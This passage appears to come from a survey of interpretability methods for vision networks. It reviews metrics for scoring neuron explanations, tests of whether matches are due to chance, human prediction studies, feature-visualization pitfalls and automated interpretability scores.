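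Another common score, class-conditional mean activity selectivity, is a unit's mean activation on one class minus its mean on everything else, divided by the sum of the two means. Unit 1199 scores 0.92 out of 1. But another AlexNet unit scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, which is odd for a measure of selectivity. Gale and colleagues point out that a unit could score a perfect 1 by responding to a single image of a class and to nothing else.

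Gale and colleagues say that what counts as a "detector" is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit activates on most images of the object and most images that activate it show the object. Any unit that meets this standard has an IoU above one third on those images, more than eight times the Network Dissection cutoff. Gale and colleagues conclude that networks like AlexNet have no object detectors in their hidden layers. That may be too strong, since they tested units mostly against ImageNet's own classes, and a unit that detects orange-and-black wings well would still do badly as a Monarch detector. But the names that earlier researchers had given these units were wrong, or at least given much too confidently.

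### A common form for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that nearly all these evaluations have the same structure, which they call NeuronEval. It has three ingredients:

- an **activation vector**, which lists the unit's activation on every input in the probing dataset;
- a **concept vector**, which lists whether the concept is present in each of the same inputs, or how probable it is;
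- a **metric**, which turns the two vectors into one score.

An "input" can be an image, a pixel or a token. The concept vector can come from an existing dataset, from human raters or from another model. Network Dissection uses pixels as inputs, takes the concept vector from the labels in the Broden dataset, and compares it with the unit's activations using intersection over union (IoU). Researchers can also ask a language model to predict a unit's activations from a written explanation, then use those predictions as the concept vector and correlate them with the real activations.

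Many metrics first convert each activation to yes or no, for instance by counting the top 1% as "active". Each input then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the unit is active and whether the concept is present. Let *b* be the number of inputs with both, *u* the number with only the unit active, *c* the number with only the concept present, and *n* the number with neither.

- **Recall** = *b* / (*b* + *u*), the share of activating inputs that contain the concept.
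- **Precision** = *b* / (*b* + *c*), the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit.
- **IoU** = *b* / (*b* + *u* + *c*).
- **F1** = 2*b* / (2*b* + *u* + *c*), the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order.
- **Accuracy** = (*b* + *n*) / (*b* + *u* + *c* + *n*), the share of inputs where label and activation agree.

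These definitions treat the explanation as a prediction of the unit's activity. Many papers instead treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps recall and precision. For example, Gale and colleagues call the 59 out of 60 for Monarchs "precision", but it is recall here. Under the definitions here, high precision supports "the unit responds to X" and high recall supports "the unit responds only to X".

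Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active on the first three. The table gives scores for four possible explanations, with F1 and correlation calculated from the same six pictures.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
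| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

For a unit that activates on pets, recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", because everything that activates the unit is an animal. Precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat", because all dogs and cats activate it. IoU and F1 are highest only for "pet". Recall's weakness matters in practice because the usual check has long been to ask people whether an explanation fits a unit's most activating images. That measures only recall, so "a photograph" would pass for every unit in an image classifier.

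Correlation has no value for "animal" because all six pictures contain one, and a list that never varies can't be correlated with anything. In general, correlation means Pearson's coefficient:

*r* = mean of (*a* − mean *a*)(*x* − mean *x*) / (SD of *a* × SD of *x*)

Here *a* is the activation, *x* is the entry in the concept vector, and SD is the standard deviation. Unlike IoU, this measure uses activation strengths, so it needs no threshold.

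AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random input that activates the unit has a higher concept value than a random input that doesn't, counting ties as half. *Inverse* AUC is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it. This is the score used in the wheel test.

### Two sanity tests for metrics

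The pets example suggests a way to test the metrics. Damaging the labels of a correct explanation should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues damage them in two ways. The *missing labels test* deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific ("black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats). The *extra labels test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too general ("animal" for a dog unit).

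All scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a unit counts as a success if its score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if it succeeds for more than 90% of units in both tests. It must do so for real units in vision and language models and for simulated ideal units whose activations match a concept perfectly.

The table shows how often each of the 18 metrics succeeded on real units. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, on units whose function is known.

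| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | Pearson's *r* | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| **Cosine similarity** | Like correlation, but without subtracting the means | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| **AUPRC** | Average precision as the cutoff on the concept value changes (area under the precision–recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
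| **F1** | See above | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| **IoU** | See above | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with unit and concept swapped | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.69 |
| WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) | How much likelier the concept is on activating inputs than overall, on a log scale | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |
| Recall | See above | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracy on activating and on other inputs | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
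| AUC | See above | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are strong activators | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Precision | See above | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with unit and concept swapped | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| Inverse AUC | See above | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | Mean activation with the concept minus mean activation without it | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
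| Accuracy | See above | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | Correlation of ranks on the same kind of sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.34 |

Only the five metrics in bold pass. Oikarinen and colleagues call WPMI and inverse AUPRC borderline. Whether WPMI passes depends on its settings, and inverse AUPRC fails only on simulated units that are active on half of all inputs.

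Most of the failures occur because many units are rarely active. Take a unit that is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and an explanation that matches it perfectly. Now add the label to 10 inputs on which the unit is inactive. Half of the explanation's predictions of activity are now false, but label and activation still agree on 9,990 inputs, so accuracy only falls from 1 to 0.999. Balanced accuracy falls to 0.9995, and recall stays at 1. By contrast, IoU falls to 10/20 = 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71.

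Deleting 5 of the 10 correct labels has a similar effect. Accuracy is 0.9995 and precision is still 1, while IoU is again 0.5. Thousands of inputs have neither the concept nor any activity, so a metric that counts them as correct makes almost every explanation look good. This matters a great deal for SAE features, because researchers train sparse autoencoders so that each feature is rarely active.

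Most of these problems disappear on balanced data. Deleting half the labels lowers inverse AUC by 0.17 for simulated units that are active on half the inputs, but by only 0.0003 for units active on one input in a thousand. The wheel test can use this score because its groups are equally large. On an ordinary collection of photographs, the score would be nearly useless for choosing between "wheel" and "car wheel".

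Randomly deleted labels may not resemble a real mistake about a unit, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with real broader and narrower categories. The same metrics passed and failed, but the researchers slightly overstate the similarity when they call the results essentially identical. Balanced accuracy, for instance, succeeded for 0% of units with random extra labels and for 65% with real broader categories, though both count as failures.

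Failing metrics remain in use. *LINE* (2026), a method that writes explanations with a language model, uses a benchmark called CoSy, which generates images of the proposed concept and compares them with ordinary photographs through inverse AUC and MAD. These metrics suit the benchmark because nobody has checked the ordinary photographs for the concept, so some probably contain it without being labelled. The metrics hardly react to missing labels, but they also can't penalize an explanation for being too narrow. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports a similar AUC alongside a correlation score, which is safer than reporting AUC alone. Another remedy, which Oikarinen and colleagues credit to Huang and colleagues, is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combine the two into F1.

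### Units whose function is known

A metric could pass both sanity tests and still be bad at finding the right explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested the metrics on units whose function is known in advance, mostly from the last layer of a classifier. For example, training makes the "tiger shark" unit in that layer respond to tiger sharks, so the right explanation is "tiger shark".

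With 1,000 such units and 1,000 class names, there are a million possible pairs, of which 1,000 are right. A good metric gives the right pairs higher scores than the wrong ones. The researchers scored each metric's ranking by AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one. (This is a second use of AUPRC, to score the metrics themselves.) Averaged over several models and datasets, correlation scored highest, at 0.88.

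The five metrics that passed the sanity tests ranked highest, but the lowest two, F1 and IoU, scored 0.814, only slightly above inverse balanced accuracy (0.809) and precision (0.804), which both failed. The gap may be small because most wrong labels in such a list are unrelated to the unit, like "toaster" for a shark unit, and almost any metric can rule those out. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that correlation does better than F1 and IoU because converting activations to yes or no loses information.

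Cosine similarity came second but has a serious flaw. In the pets example, its score is 1 for "pet" and 0.71 for "animal". Adding 1 to all six activations, so that the unit gives 2 for pets and 1 for everything else, changes the scores to 0.89 for "pet" and 0.95 for "animal". The wrong explanation now scores higher, even though the next layer could cancel the added constant and leave the network's output unchanged. When the researchers did the same to the units of a bird classifier, the AUPRC of cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other metric changed. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the means first.

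They caution that passing the sanity tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be good. They also note that last-layer units may differ systematically from the hidden units people want explained.

### Scores of real explanations

The 0.88 measures how well correlation separates correct explanations from wrong ones, not how strongly explanations of hidden units correlate with their activations.

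Measuring that correlation with human labels is expensive, because raters have to label every input, not just the top few. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at about $600 per explanation. Raters also got 13% of labels wrong. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs, raters with that error rate would report it in about 6,500 photographs that don't contain it and 43 or 44 that do.

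They reduced the cost to $0.72 in two steps. First, they showed raters mainly the images likely to affect the correlation, and weighted each image to correct for the selection bias. Second, they combined the raters' answers with a prior guess from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They expected the estimates to be off by 12% to 16% on average.

They used this method to compare five ways of writing explanations, on 100 hidden units in each of two ImageNet classifiers. The best had an average correlation of 0.19, and the other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. A correlation of 0.19 means the explanation accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Errors by the raters lower these figures somewhat, and each explanation was limited to a single concept or short description, which works poorly for polysemantic units. Even so, a typical one-line explanation accounts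 for very little of what a hidden unit does.

The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. The others focus on the strongest activations. The two methods that used large language models did no better than simpler ones. Network Dissection did not reach the human round because it scored only 0.12 and 0.03 on the two networks in an automated preliminary round, against 0.24 and 0.30 for the best single-concept method. The researchers think that Broden lacks the animal species that matter to ImageNet classifiers. Network Dissection is also designed for units that produce a map of activations, which the units in the second network don't.

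### Testing whether a match is due to chance

Statistical significance is the usual safeguard against the false detectors that appear by chance in any large search, but it shows less than people often think.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed a label if at least 80% of images of the concept activated the neuron. Of 64 neurons, 32 passed, and 29 of those were also significantly more active on the concept than on other images. But the neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of images of its concept and on 53% of other images. It does respond more often to snowy mountains, but anyone who took the label to mean that it responds only to them would be badly misled.

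Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied a stricter standard of selectivity. They looked for "grandmother cells", neuroscientists' name for cells that respond to one concept and nothing else, in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The network was predicting outcomes for emergency department patients, and the concepts were the patients' diagnostic codes, such as "transport accidents".

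Their method starts from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing a diagnosis reduces uncertainty about a neuron's activation. For each neuron and concept, they calculate *p*, the share of all 2,304 neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high, and define the pair's *surprisal* as −log *p*. The neuron's *selectivity* for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of the neuron's surprisals for all concepts, so a neuron whose mutual information is unusually high for just one concept has a selectivity near 1 for that concept.

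The null hypothesis is that no neuron prefers any concept. If the scores are also independent of each other, *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the surprisal follows an exponential distribution. With *C* concepts, the chance that a selectivity of at least *s* arises by luck is then

(1 − *s*)^(*C* − 1)

For 20 concepts and a selectivity of 0.5, this probability is about 2 in a million. However, 2,304 neurons and 20 concepts make 46,080 pairs, and each pair gets two tests, one for surprisal and one for selectivity. Knauer and Rodner therefore multiply the smaller of the two probabilities by the total number of tests, here 92,160. The result is 0.18, which is not significant.

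For each of four prediction tasks, they tested the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity:

| Task | Concept | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalization | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

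Two of the four are significant. No neuron in the study had a selectivity above 0.73, so Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells. The 0.73 is easy to misread because it comes from ranks, and some neuron has to rank first for each concept, however weak the association. The neuron in the last row has the highest possible surprisal but a p-value of 1.

The p-values depend on an assumption of independence, which is doubtful here because neurons in one network influence each other and diagnoses tend to occur together. The follow-up paper, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), drops the assumption. It shuffles the diagnoses among patients many times, keeping each patient's set of codes intact, and recalculates every score after each shuffle. A real pair's score has to exceed the highest scores found anywhere in the shuffled data. *ConceptTracer* also calculates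 selectivity from the mutual information itself rather than from ranks.

Fewer than 1% of neurons were both significantly associated with a concept and selective for it. The leading concepts also changed. For transfers to intensive care, mental disorders and depressive episodes replaced congenital malformations. The follow-up also used a newer version of TabPFN and dropped rare diagnoses, so the new statistics may not explain these differences, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the first study's two neurons.

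Choosing the best of many labels also inflates the winner's score, even when the match isn't pure luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats labelling a unit as the reverse of training a classifier, because the unit is fixed and the search is for the concept. As in ordinary training, the score can be higher on the data used for the search than on new data, and the paper derives a limit on this gap. It also proposes reporting a set of candidate concepts with a statistical guarantee, instead of a single winner. For the "windows" unit below, such a set might contain both answers.

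### What labels leave open

A search through labels can only return a concept that somebody has labelled. Bau and colleagues note that a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if the concept is missing from Broden. The method may also return the nearest label it has. For one AlexNet unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method gave "crosswalk". For another, they wrote "windows" and it gave "chequered". Both "windows" and "chequered" may fit the images that activate the second unit most, but only a unit that detects chequered patterns would be expected to respond to a chessboard.

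Newer methods have loosened this restriction. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), for example, describes a method that doesn't need a fixed list of concepts labelled by people in advance. The concept vector then depends on what a model detects in each image, so the model's errors lead to errors in claims about the unit. Even an open vocabulary doesn't help when a unit responds to a pattern that people have no word for.

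Even a perfect correlation would support only a claim about which inputs activate a unit, not a causal claim about how the unit affects the output. The rotation experiment shows how much the two can differ. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the rotated network gives the same output as the original for every possible image, yet the original has five times as many unique detectors.

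## Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

People can often recognize a pattern they have no word for. After seeing nine images that strongly activate a unit, someone may be able to pick out a tenth without being able to say what the ten have in common. So researchers can test whether people understand a unit by asking them to predict how it will respond to new images, without using labels or written explanations.

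### The forced-choice task

The usual test comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people perceive things. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, brought it to units in the middle of a network. A trial goes like this:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen, and nine from the bottom of the unit's range on the other side.
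2. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between them. One strongly activates the unit and the other comes from the bottom of its range.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

Guessing gives an average score of 50%. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 80% means they know it on 60% of trials and get half of the rest right by luck.

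The task tests whether the reference images help a person predict the unit's response. The result is evidence about whether people can understand the unit, but not about whether the network uses it.

Asking people to predict a unit's response is also a weak test of any particular name for the unit. If the query images show a bicycle wheel and a forest, participants who think unit 142 responds to wheels, to round things or to vehicles will all correctly pick the wheel. A polysemantic unit can score well too, if the reference images show each thing it responds to.

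### Photographs against synthesized images

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how much feature visualizations help people predict a unit's response, and included natural photographs only as a baseline. They used InceptionV1 and tested ten people in their first experiment. Participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no reference images. With photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

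A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. Experts on such networks did no better than laypeople. With one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthesized images. With the full set of eighteen, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesized images. The direction of the gap is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because the 72% is ten points lower than the first experiment's figure for the same arrangement.

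Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task because the query images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural images. That is fair if the aim is prediction, but feature visualization was supposed to reveal what causes a unit to respond, which this task doesn't test.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test whether people can predict a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who knows this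 will pick the copy with the eyes visible, while someone who thinks it responds to dogs in general may pick the wrong one.

They collected answers from 50 crowd workers in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesized | 67% |
| Photographs | 66–67% |
| Photographs and synthesized images mixed | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

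Synthesized images helped people understand what causes a unit to respond no better than photographs did, and neither helped much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that definition, feature visualizations raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points here, compared with roughly 30 in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object, a rule that ignores the unit, was right 63% of the time.

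Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so careless workers don't explain the low scores. But the task may be too coarse. A large square can cover both a dog's eyes and its snout, so knowing exactly which one the unit responds to doesn't always help. People also tended to do better when the unit's activation differed more between the two copies.

### Why a feature visualization can mislead

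Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualization need not have anything to do with how a unit responds to photographs. They did so by adding a small "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Let *F* be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and *D* that of a unit that responds to donuts. *E* is the output of a small classifier that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. With a large constant *k*, the circuit they describe amounts to a new unit with the activation

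*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

Let *k* be 1,000. For a photograph of a feather with *F* = 8 and *D* = 0, the first term is ReLU(−1,000) = 0 and the second is ReLU(8) = 8, so the new unit behaves like the feather unit. For a synthesized image, *E* is 0, so the second term is 0 and *A* equals *D*. Visualizing the new unit therefore produces an image of a donut, even though the unit ignores donuts in photographs.

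Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer a false picture in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their second method needs no classifier. It works because synthesized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. They added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest value seen on photographs. These made the synthesized images for all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, look nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

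Few networks will contain a deliberate trick like this, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept. To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, they compared the paths that different images take through the layers. A good visualization of a "cat" unit should activate many of the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. The researchers used the similarity between two cat photographs as the upper benchmark and the similarity between photographs of different classes as the lower one. The networks processed visualizations largely along different paths from photographs.

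Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That conclusion seems too strong, since people who saw only synthesized reference images still predicted responses to photographs well above chance. A network may process an exaggerated image of a cat along an unusual path, even if the image correctly shows the feature a unit responds to.

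They also prove that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only if the researcher already knows a lot about the network's structure, so no such guarantee is possible for a network treated as a black box. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −2 and 1 responds most to a dark pixel between two bright ones. Someone who already knows that the neuron computes a weighted sum can infer from this image which weights are positive and which is negative. For someone who doesn't know this, the neuron could be computing any function, and the image would not show how it responds to any other input.

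### Larger networks and harder questions

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the forced-choice task to ask whether larger networks and training sets make units easier to understand. They tested 767 units in nine image models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. They collected 133,310 responses from crowd workers, and 76,000 of these passed all the quality checks.

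With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied between models. They were slightly less accurate on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old. They did better with natural exemplars than with synthesized images in every model where the researchers tried both.

"No gain from scale" here means no large gain. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice. They could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

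The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task. For each unit, the strong reference images came from the 180 images that activated it most, and the strong query images came from the next 20. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so the strong query images were all in the top 0.02%. The weak ones came from the images that activated the unit least.

The researchers then repeated the test on two models, using less extreme query images. Even at the 99th percentile, where about 12,800 images activate the unit more than the query image does, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthesized images. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

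Suppose that 5% of the 1.28 million images show a wheel, and that unit 142 responds more strongly to all of them than to any other image. An image at the 99th percentile would then still show a wheel, and the question would be about as easy as before. A sharp drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the pattern people see in the top images no longer separates strong responses from weak ones, even within the top few per cent. The 80% score shows that people can tell a unit's extremes apart, which is much less than understanding how it usually behaves.

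The harder test would be unfair if the top images belonged to a separate group that activates the unit for a different reason. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at 15 units and found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This makes a separate group less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit that responds strongly to dogs and at half strength to shaggy rugs could also have a smooth distribution. The experiment also doesn't show whether the exemplars leave out part of what the unit responds to or whether there is no simple pattern to find.

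Units that scored well on the easy task did not reliably score well on the harder ones, so a researcher who wants a unit that people understand across its range can't just pick the one with the highest score on the easy task.

### Answers by elimination

Participants can also get the easy questions right without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating reference images show corn, and one of the query images shows corn, the other must be the right answer. Three participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

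*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little or nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should then have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer design that splits an image into patches).

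The baseline therefore differs between models, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is over 26 points above its own.

But subtracting the baseline puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because its baseline of 60% leaves only 40 points to gain. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4, or about 57% for both. The control experiment is good evidence that the small difference in raw scores means little, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

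### Replacing the participant with a similarity model

Experiments with people are expensive. The 2023 study estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet, about seven thousand of them, would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do. They call the result the machine interpretability score. Computing it takes five steps:

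1. Choose strong and weak reference images and a pair of query images, as in the task for people.
2. Use DreamSim to compare each query image with each reference image.
3. For each query image, average its similarity to the strong references and subtract its average similarity to the weak ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the strong query image and Δ₋ for the weak one.
4. Calculate the probability of a right answer, *p* = σ(*α*(Δ₊ − Δ₋)). The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, and the constant *α* sets how confident the answers are.
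5. Average *p* over 20 pairs of query images.

For example, suppose the strong query image has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.20 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ is 0.40. If the weak query image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.45, Δ₋ is −0.20 and the difference is 0.60. If *α* were 5, *p* would be σ(3), or about 0.95.

The researchers fitted *α*, the only free parameter, to people's scores for 5% of the units in the 2023 data. The machine's scores for individual units then correlated with people's scores at 0.80. The researchers estimate that even a perfect method could reach only about 0.82, because each human score is based on only about 30 answers and is noisy. The correlation depends heavily on the choice of similarity model, and two older models reached only about 0.5 and 0.7.

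A correlation with existing data is less convincing than a successful prediction, so they also ran a new experiment. They used the score to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The average machine scores were 0.99 for the easiest units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hardest. They gave the task to 236 crowd workers, who did best on the units with high scores, worst on those with low scores, and in between on random units from the earlier study. The correlation for the new units was 0.85.

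This is strong evidence that the score predicts how people do on the easy forced-choice task. The score also shares that task's weaknesses, including the shortcut by elimination. The difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ is the sum of two parts. The first is how much better the strong query image matches the strong references than the weak query image does, which is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 in the example. The second is how much better the weak query image matches the weak references than the strong query image does, which is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. If the first part were zero, the strong references would not help at all, but *p* would still be σ(1.25), or about 0.78.

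A high score doesn't show that a unit has learned anything either. The average score for an untrained ResNet-50 was above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour, which is easy to match. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest, but haven't shown, that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

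Scoring units without human participants made it affordable to test more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with participants. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54). The most understandable units scored about 0.95 in almost every model, so most of the difference between models came from their least understandable units.

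*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes replacing the forced choice with an odd-one-out task, again answered by similarity models. The task measures how consistent a unit's most activating inputs are with one another. A second version compares units to estimate how many different concepts a set of them covers. A thousand units that all respond to blue could each score very well for consistency, and only the second version would show that they cover the same concept.

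### Neurons against learned features

All of these comparisons between models used neurons or channels. If a network spreads its features over mixtures of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a test of single neurons may make the network look harder to understand than it is.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with dictionary elements, which are directions that a separate method learns from a layer's activations. SAE features are an example, but this study used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activations as sums of learned directions and allows no negative numbers. For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated it and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the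 strongest, and tested people on it and on the neuron.

In two of the three experiments, they also tried to prevent participants from answering by elimination. They chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories if necessary. If the strongly activating images all showed fish, for instance, participants could no longer succeed just by rejecting images of dogs.

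| Network | Categories matched | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary elements did better than neurons each time, by 4 to 9 points, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. The networks' outputs were at least as sensitive to the dictionary elements as to the neurons, so the elements were relevant to the outputs as well as easy to recognize.

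The study shows less about dictionaries as a whole. Its method picks out the most common pattern among a neuron's top images, so it's not surprising that the chosen direction looks more consistent than the neuron. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries learned from a layer's full range of activations still need testing. When they looked through the trials, they also found that matching the categories had only partly removed the shortcut. In an exploratory test with the machine interpretability score, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had found no systematic difference between a layer's original units and the features of two kinds of SAE.

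The choice of unit did affect the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same when people judged neurons, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher when they judged dictionary elements. The finding that scale brings no improvement may therefore apply only to neurons and channels.

### Features of newer vision models

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers. Two were older models trained on labelled images, the small ViT-S and the medium-sized ViT-B. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. All four were about the size of ViT-B.

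The researchers dropped the forced choice so that participants couldn't answer by eliminating the wrong option. Participants saw a synthesized image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those photographs. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Another group described the feature in their own words.

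The score for a click depends on how active the feature is at that point compared with the rest of the photograph. A point with average activity scores 50, and the most active point scores 100. If the average lies at the 70th percentile of the heatmap, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway between the average and the top, so it scores 75. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

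| Model | Clicks | Clicks, second heatmap method | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below both supervised models on clicks and on agreement. The gap is large for DINOv2 and SigLIP, but for DINOv3 and CLIP it depends on how the heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is active, are calculated. With a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtake ViT-S. The supervised models still do better on the descriptions, which don't depend on clicks being scored correctly. But the test may suit those models,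 because they learned from human categories and the test photographs came from ImageNet, which is organized by such categories.

Colin and colleagues also report that understandability is unrelated to performance on other tasks, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlations between understandability and ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. These are not statistically significant for six models, but they are close to the −0.54 found across 835 models using the machine score. Understandability was related to locality, in that people did better with models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions.

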